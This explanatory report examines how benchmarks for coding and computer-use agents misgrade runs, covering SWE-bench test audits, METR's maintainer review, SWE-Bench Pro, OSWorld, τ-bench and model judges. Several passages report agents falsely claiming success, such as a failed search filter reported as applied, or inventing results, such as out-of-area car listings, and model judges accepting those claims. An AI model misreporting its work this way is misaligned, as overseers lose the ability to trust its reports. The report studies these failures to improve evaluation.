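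Some of those 2,184 patches may be acceptable. The new tests are based on the human fix, and on 53 tasks the team found and corrected tests that required incidental details of it. Leaving out those tasks entirely reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. One remaining test rejects 25 patches for a Django task because, unlike the human fix, they don't convert a database password to text before passing it on. A maintainer could reasonably say that the password should be text already. The team examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that adding tests can only lower the number of passing patches, and that whether the newly rejected ones are faulty depends on the assumptions behind the new tests. The 19.8% is therefore probably closer to an upper estimate.

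These percentages are shares of passing patches, whereas the false-pass rate is the share of runs that should have failed but passed. The three agents in Wang and colleagues' study had an average score of 58.5%. If 6.4 of those points were false passes, the true rate was about 52%, and the grader passed about 13% of the runs that should have failed. For the top agent in SWE-ABS, the same calculation gives 16.6/37.8, or 44%. Part of the difference comes from the stricter tests. Another likely reason is that strong agents tend to fail narrowly, and a limited set of tests is worst at catching near misses.

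### METR's maintainer study

Tests can't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues. They recruited four active maintainers of SWE-bench projects, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 Verified issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

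The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

Reviewers disagree with each other, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

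| Maintainers' verdict | How far the automated score exceeds it |
|---|---|
| Would merge, adjusted for the 68% baseline | 24.2 points |
| Would merge, unadjusted | 34.9 points |
| At least 80% of the way to mergeable, unadjusted | 23.8 points |

The first two rows imply that, on average, about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, with adjusted sizes from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

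METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this barely changed the results.

The 68% adjustment matters more. It is equivalent to the Rogan-Gladen correction with a false-fail rate of 32% and a false-pass rate of zero, so it assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they do accept some bad patches, the true gap is larger than 24.2 points. But a maintainer might have accepted some of the old human patches because they recognised them, in which case the real baseline would be lower than 68% and the true gap smaller.

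The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 13 points, which by itself would allow an adjusted gap from 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. Even 16 points is a large gap, so the main finding seems solid.

The evidence about progress over time is much weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate grew faster than the automated score. Five models and three projects are too few to show whether the gap is widening.

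METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. The exact figures are unreliable because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, but they show that a moderate difference in scores can become a several-fold difference in a measure that forecasters use.

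### Broken code and unwelcome code

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch that had passed the tests: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. A patch that doesn't fix the issue or breaks other code is a false pass, because SWE-bench counted the issue as resolved when it wasn't. A working patch with poor style is a correct pass under SWE-bench's definition, and fails only if success means the project would merge the code. Better tests would catch more of the broken patches but still accept the badly written ones.

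METR charts the reasons for each model without giving their shares as numbers, but its progress ratings allow a rough split. Counting a patch as successful once it is 80% of the way to mergeable reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap comes from patches the maintainers rated as nearly ready. The rest comes from patches that needed more work, which could mean fixing how the code functions or rewriting poor code, since the rating covers both.

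If 11% to 20% of passing patches don't work, as the studies that added tests suggest, then broken code accounts for about 6 to 11 points of METR's average automated score of 58%. That is between a quarter and a half of the 24.2-point gap. Code quality and other objections would account for the remaining 13 to 18 points. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different agents and projects, but it suggests that better tests alone would not close the gap.

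The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had few extra merges compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on quality, where the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, even though it passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 (61 passing patches to 60).

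METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. Better prompting might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without continuous integration (the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change), and the issues were old. All the patches came from one kind of agent software, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models could do better. In other respects the study was generous to the agents, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR removed leftover debugging files by hand.

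### Benchmarks that grade for merging

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in July. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes its 150 tasks, written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects who spent more than 40 hours on each task.

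The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and non-blockers, such as readability. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, a patch that meets every blocker and 70% of the total weight scores 70%, but one that meets 90% and fails a blocker scores zero. Unlike in the airline booking example, partial credit can't raise the overall score above the share of patches that pass every blocker.

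Some blockers concern design. In one task, the agent must add a helper function that prints warnings to standard error and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. This doesn't change the output, but if a developer later changed where the helper sends its text, the lines of one warning would end up in different places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero, although a grader that checked only the output would pass it.

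FrontierCode also grades the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail. It uses a model to adapt the reference tests to the agent's code, to avoid rejecting good patches over details such as function names. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cognition has kept the tasks private to avoid contamination.

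Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Current models evidently still produce many patches that miss these standards. But the table can't be used to update METR's 24-point gap. The tasks became larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each change lowered the scores. Grading against a written rubric also differs from a maintainer's decision about a particular patch.

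*SWE-Gate* (2026) is better suited to separating broken code from working code that a reviewer would reject. It turns requirements that reviewers raised in real pull requests, such as not changing a public interface, into tests that run separately from the functional ones. Every task comes with one patch that works but violates the reviewer's requirement and another that works and meets it. Evaluators can report how often an agent's code works and how often it also meets the reviewer's requirement.

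Merge decisions on real projects are not a fully reliable standard for judging patches. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests from five coding agents. Many remained unmerged because of failing tests or incomplete fixes, but others were left unmerged because of workflow or timing issues that had little to do with the code. METR avoided this problem by asking maintainers whether they would merge each patch.

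Maintainers also merge code that doesn't work as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered the improvement, while 9 had no significant effect or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the original slow code, so the maintainer could not have used them to tell whether the fix worked. A benchmark that measured success only by merging would count all 30 as passes.

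## SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld: graders that also reject correct work

The hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified reject some working patches as well as accepting some broken ones. By early 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

### OpenAI's audit of often-failed tasks

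OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required one particular way of writing the fix. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. A patch that displays type hints correctly but gives its helper another name therefore fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

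In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour the description didn't ask for. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function called `nthroot_mod` that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The human fix resolved three separate issues with this function, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one, a missing root at x = 0. Models often added the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

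The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The selection also made lenient tests hard to find, because o3 would usually pass a task whose tests accept broken patches, and such a task would rarely have been among the 138.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for tests that are too strict. Two AI models read each task's description and tests, and the study flagged a task only when both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks where it was already known whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the Verified tasks, or 23%. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of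 the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. Auditing the tasks that agents fail will therefore find far more overly strict tests than auditing a random selection.

One flagged test passes only if Django's date widget returns exactly "0-0-0" when a user enters an impossibly large year, although the issue requires only that the widget not crash. To see how much such tests lower agents' scores, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the loosened tests, 61% of the patches passed. Counting these as successes would raise a submission's score by up to 12 percentage points.

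That is an upper limit, because a weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was unfair. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the loosened tests were also clearly too weak. One accepted any absolute path containing "pylint", including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks drawn from a wider range of projects. OpenAI recommended it from February to July 2026, then withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

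An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overly strict tests were one of the main problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

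Agents can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The shorter list of broken tasks has 200 entries, which leaves 531 others, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It may have guessed the unstated details, remembered them from training, or benefited from tests that checked too little. It would therefore be wrong to add 30 points to a model's score to make up for the broken tasks.

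OpenAI calls that last fault low coverage and counted it among its four main categories. It was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30) according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. The true number could be higher, because the screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are much better evidence about strict tests than about lenient ones, and the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no second review.

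An audit of random tasks gave a different impression. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, covers 100 tasks that its author reviewed with Claude's help, and names lenient tests as the most common issue. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The post also reports the opposite fault in a task from the software project flipt, where the tests require the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a correct patch fails. The post's ranking of the faults is weak evidence because one person did the audit and relied heavily on a model's judgement, but the audit suggests that OpenAI's method may have missed many lenient tests.

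In May 2026, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve's own summary gives 8% and 25%.

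If these are the false-pass and false-fail rates, the formula for grader error implies that an agent's score would match its true success rate at about 26%. SWE-Bench Pro would overstate the success rates of weaker agents and understate those of stronger ones. An agent that truly solved 60% of the tasks would score 49%.

This audit is well designed to measure the net error, because it covers both passes and failures on randomly chosen tasks. Its numbers are less reliable. A faulty test affects all 30 attempts at its task, so the 900 runs provide much less information than 900 independent runs would. The audit also counts the model judge's own mistakes as test errors. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, in which its own benchmark had error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%.

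### Computer-use benchmarks

Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop computer can often reach a goal in several ways, so a grading script can easily miss a valid solution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 published runs that five benchmarks for such agents had marked as failures. OSWorld tests desktop work, WorkArena tests office tasks in ServiceNow's software, and the other three test web browsing.

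| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In all, 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task but the grader marked the run as a failure. For example, one WebArena agent was failed after correctly listing five book recommendations from a forum.

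The other seven runs involved tasks that no agent could have completed. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. The graders correctly marked these runs as failures, so the problem is task validity.

Wrong verdicts were hard to identify. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The published 95% interval for the overall error rate, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts only for sample size, not for this disagreement. The rates for individual benchmarks are even less certain. For example, no errors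 were found in 24 WorkArena runs, but the true error rate could still be above 10%.

When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from the reviewers, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10. An audit based on text logs alone would have made the graders look more accurate than they were.

A grader can also become too strict after its release. Some OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser use live websites, and the grader locates information by the names and positions of elements in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues examined the 46 Chrome tasks and found that changes to the websites' layouts, addresses and functions had broken 13. They reported that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.

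That figure is probably a maximum. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so UI-TARS could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. The loss also applies only to the Chrome section, so its effect on the full OSWorld score was much smaller.

Errors in official verdicts can also make a better grader look worse. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests an AI verifier for computer-use runs by comparing its verdicts with the official ones. On OSWorld, the verifier passed 28 runs that the official grader had failed. The official grader was wrong in about 18 of those, but a developer who treated the official verdicts as correct would have counted all 28 as the verifier's errors.

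### Conversations that the grader never scored

Sometimes a run counts as a failure because it was never graded. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found hundreds of such runs in Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two kinds of agent software, one written for that benchmark and one, called the Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data, the Generalist scored 30%, 13 points below the specialised software, so general-purpose software appeared to be much less accurate.

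τ-bench computes a grade only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent one closing message and exited. The customer often never sent the signal, so the grader didn't run, and HAL stored the result as a zero. The grader had scored 98% of the specialised software's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

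Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose to 43%, which turned the 13-point gap into a tie. It still trailed on seven of the nine individual models, down from eight, though mostly by a few points.

Most of the improvement came from tasks that only require reading the database, where τ-bench also passes an agent that does nothing. The correction made the comparison fair by applying the same lenient rule to both kinds of software, but it didn't make 43% an accurate measure of customer service. The evidence of false fails is much clearer on tasks that require changing the database, where the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. Liu found 23 ungraded runs on those tasks that met the benchmark's rule, and the agent had made the required change in each.

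HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks. The leaderboard now describes the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, but the scores have not changed. Liu recommends publishing every result with the share of runs that the grader scored. A reader who saw "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have known not to compare the two kinds of software.

HAL's saved records can also mislead auditors. To compute a grade, τ-bench carries out the correct actions in the same environment the agent used, and the records list those actions as if the agent had taken them. This affects 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent made no tool calls, but the record shows the full correct sequence. An auditor who relied on such a record could mistake a real failure for a false fail.

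Regrading old runs can also create new errors. τ²-bench has a command that regrades saved runs with its current grader. On four files of telecom runs, it failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the tools the simulated customer had used. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score.

### Why auditing one kind of verdict is not enough

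An audit of failures can find false fails but not false passes, so it can only raise a score, while an audit of passes can only lower it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how often the five benchmarks pass runs that should have failed.

The net error depends on both kinds of mistake and on how many runs passed. Let r be the reported success rate, a the share of passes that are wrong, and b the share of failures that are wrong. Then

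reported rate − true rate = r·a − (1 − r)·b

Both shares are fractions of the grader's verdicts, unlike the false-pass and false-fail rates. Dong and colleagues found 16 false fails among 150 failures, so b = 10.7%.

Suppose that figure held for an agent with a reported score of 40%. Of every 100 runs, 60 would be marked as failures, and about 6.4 of those would be false fails. If 16% of the 40 passes were also wrong, the errors would cancel and the reported score would be right. For an agent with a reported score of 80%, the same b would give only 2.1 false fails per 100 runs, and errors in 2.7% of the passes would cancel them. Without a sample of passes, we can't tell whether either score is too high or too low.

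Two audits of SWE-bench Verified each looked for grading errors in one direction, and their results are hard to combine. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests, which then rejected about 73 passing patches for each of its 30 agents. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, which then accepted 1,331 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, or about 44 per agent. Subtracting one from the other suggests that scores are about 29 tasks too high, or nearly 6 points. With SWE-ABS's more cautious count of rejections, the difference shrinks to about 2 points. But both audits give upper estimates, the two groups of 30 may not be identical, and some patches that pass the loosened tests might fail the strengthened ones. It is therefore still uncertain whether scores are too high or too low overall, at least if success means fixing the issue rather than satisfying a maintainer.

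Counting a grader's defects may understate how lenient it is. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders for its tasks, which ask agents to revive old software. Of these, 24 failed correct work and two passed incorrect work. Part of this imbalance may come from how defects are found. Running a known correct program through a grader immediately exposes a check that is too strict, but exposing one that is too lenient requires someone to write a wrong program that passes. One of the two lenient defects was also serious, giving full marks on a fluid-simulation task to a 134-line program that simulated nothing and only evaluated formulas printed in the task description.

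Zhang and colleagues, who tested τ²-bench's grader with altered solutions in *Veritas*, also looked for both kinds of fault in other benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, which uses a model as a judge, the judge rejected a reworded correct answer on 47 of 500 tasks and changed its verdict on identical input on 72. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a deliberately corrupted result. This method avoids the bias of one-sided audits because it doesn't depend on which runs passed. But it can't show how often real agents produce such answers, so it can't measure the error in a score.

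To estimate that error, an evaluator needs random samples of both passes and failures. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that diagnose the failures of search agents, reports such a check. People reviewed 100 of the grader's passes and 100 of its failures without seeing the verdicts. They rejected 14 of the passes and accepted 21 of the failures. At those error rates, the reported pass rate would be 7 points too high if the grader had passed 80% of all outputs, and 10.5 points too low if it had passed 30%. The two kinds of error would cancel out if it had passed 60%.

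The two samples therefore have to be weighted by the number of runs each represents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this with a small sample of positive, negative and borderline verdicts from each of its model judges. With only ten runs per judge, the check can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but can't measure its error rate precisely. Even 100 reviews of each kind would still leave the net error uncertain by about 5 points either way, for a reported rate of 60% and the error shares in *SearchAuditor*.

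The sample should also include many different tasks, because one faulty test can produce the same wrong verdict on every attempt. Evaluators should draw a separate sample for each agent being compared, since a and b change with the agent's ability and style. They should also separate runs that never reached the grader from graded failures. In HAL's case, a reviewer who mixed the two would have found many false fails and might have blamed τ-bench's grading rule, which had never been applied to those runs.

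## Model judges that accept failed computer-use runs

Grading scripts like those in OSWorld and WebArena exist only for tasks prepared in advance, and most need access to the machine or website the agent used. Developers who want to grade runs on other tasks, or who have kept only recordings, usually use a model judge. They also use judges to choose training data and to reward agents during training, where a false pass reinforces the behaviour that failed.

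A typical judge receives the user's instruction, a few screenshots, and a text log of the agent's actions and reasoning, including its closing message. It returns a verdict of success or failure with a short explanation. The screenshots usually come from the end of the run, and the judge can't open files or scroll down a page. If an agent edits a document and reports saving the changes, that report may be the judge's only evidence that they were saved.

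### Online-Mind2Web and the 90% scores

By early 2025, the developers of some web agents were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a model-judged benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. At least two people graded each run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use, whose developers had claimed nearly 90% on WebVoyager.

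The judge accounts for only part of that drop. WebVoyager's tasks were also easier. A simple agent that typed a query into Google and looked for the answer in a search result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the new tests, agents also had instructions not to use Google, and the open-source agents had a 25-step limit.

Xue and colleagues graded the new Browser Use runs with WebVoyager's judging method, using GPT-4o as the judge. Its verdicts matched the human verdicts 71% of the time. Even if every mismatch had been a false pass, the judge would have raised Browser Use's score only from 30% to 59%. If the judge was about as accurate on the original tasks, it could account for at most half of the 60-point difference.

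The false passes occurred mainly because agents made things up in their final answers. In one task, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. The list it gave as its result included one car in Wisconsin and another in California.

Xue and colleagues built a judge, WebJudge, that lists the task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and grades the run without considering the final answer. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. With GPT-4o, WebJudge overstated the success rate of all six agents, by 7.8 points on average, but with o4-mini it understated all six, by 3.8 points. Readers therefore can't infer from an agreement rate alone whether a judge's scores are too high or too low.

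### Judges and scripts err in opposite directions

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges and the official grading scripts with the verdicts of six experts on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. It measured precision (the share of accepted runs that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the grader accepted).

No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge accepted were failures. The scripts had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they rejected 44% of the successful runs (a recall of 55.9%). One script accepted only a park's name and failed an agent that answered in a full sentence that the closest national park was Acadia National Park.

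The table shows the success rates on WebArena according to each kind of grader.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both the judge and the scripts ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored it nine points below GPT-4o. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and the others' by 5 to 9, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have corrected the ranking.

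WebJudge with o4-mini soon passed the 70% mark, reaching 82% precision on the same set of runs. But its recall was 47.8%, so it rejected more than half of the successful runs. Making a judge stricter raises its precision without necessarily making it better at telling success from failure.

### OSReward

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest test so far of judges for computer-use agents. It has 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, some of them 100 steps long. The agents used models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. People wrote about 1,500 tasks, and other annotators removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, which left about 800.

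Three annotators independently graded each run after going through every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the rest and gave a final verdict, or discarded the run if its quality was too poor. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

The annotators marked a run as failed if the agent did not find or check its answer in the environment, even if the answer was right. An agent that gave the correct height of a mountain from memory would fail. The judges' instructions contained the same rule, so the test was fair. Under a looser definition of success, though, some of the judges' false passes would have been correct.

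Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges, giving each the instruction, the last five screenshots and the full text log. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 close behind. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, was the least accurate, at 69.4%.

The best judges agreed with the final verdict nearly as often as a careful person did. Annotators were not unanimous on 25% of runs. If one annotator dissented in each of those runs, the average annotator was outvoted about 8% of the time. Opus 4.8 disagreed with the final verdict about 10% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

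Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all 27 judges, and about two to one among the strongest judges. Accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors. But GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 runs and wrongly accepted about 45, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini also made slightly more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. Sun and colleagues describe accepting incomplete tasks as the leading error of every judge, but their published error rates for these three models contradict that.

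Sun and colleagues also made a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Many were failures that looked like completed tasks. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the average judge's to 52%. Because about 70% of the hard runs are failures, a judge that marked every run as a failure would also have scored 69.7%. Opus 4.8 was much more useful than such a judge because it correctly graded about 70% of both the successes and the failures. The hard set shows what kinds of run mislead judges, but its accuracy figures don't apply to an ordinary mix of runs.

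### What the error rates do to a score

The error formula from the first section converts these rates into the scores a benchmark would report. The table applies it to two imaginary agents with true success rates of 20% and 80%.

| Judge | Accuracy | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Reported for the 20% agent | Reported for the 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 27% | 75% |
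| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 21% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 40% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 63% | 91% |

Even with Opus 4.8 as the judge, about a third of the weaker agent's reported successes would be failures, and the stronger agent's score would be about five points too low. With Qwen3-VL-30B, the weaker agent's score would more than triple, and the 60-point difference between the agents would shrink to 28 points.

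GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are almost equally accurate judges, but their scores for the weaker agent would differ by 19 points. GPT-5.2 would give that agent 21%, which is nearly right only because the failed runs it accepts and the successful runs it rejects cancel out at about that success rate. It would understate the stronger agent's success rate by 20 points.

These rates would not hold for a different set of tasks. On the hard set, Opus 4.8's false-pass and false-fail rates both rise to about 30%, and the two agents would score 38% and 62%. Windows runs were the hardest for the judges to grade, and mobile runs were the easiest. On OSWorld, which Sun and colleagues used as a separate test, the judges' agreement with the official scripts fell from 76% to 57% once runs went past 16 steps, and the false-pass rate rose from 20% to 37%. To correct a score, an evaluator therefore needs error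 rates measured on similar tasks.

### Why a confident account gets through

Sun and colleagues tested what the judges relied on by changing one part of the input at a time and counting how many verdicts changed.

| Change to the judge's input | Verdicts that changed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | 7.2 points |
| Remove only the reasoning | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
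| Use different screenshots, or remove the marker that shows where the agent clicked | 5–7% | Under 0.5 points |

Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, so changing the screenshots had no more effect than chance. Giving judges anywhere from one to 16 screenshots made no consistent difference either.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account and so accept failed runs that end with a claim of success. The experiment supports this only indirectly. Removing the text made the judges less accurate because it also contains useful evidence, such as what the agent typed into a search box. None of these tests removed all the screenshots, so they don't show that judges ignore the screenshots.

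Individual cases support this explanation. In one OSReward run, the task was to run a command that shows the status of a code repository. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account persuaded judges that it had done the task. Lù and colleagues describe a task to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation.

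The judges in OSReward were told that the log might contain false claims of success and that the actions in it might not have worked. This general warning was evidently not enough to keep them from accepting failed runs.

### Longer reasoning, voting and better rubrics

Longer reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 improved from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. This suggests that strong judges rarely fail because they reason too little, and more reasoning can't help when the input lacks the decisive evidence.

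Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges tended to make the same ones. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, and it cost several times as much. Sun and colleagues note that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. That is less encouraging than it sounds, because a pool of two judges, one that passes every run and one that fails every run, would reach 100%.

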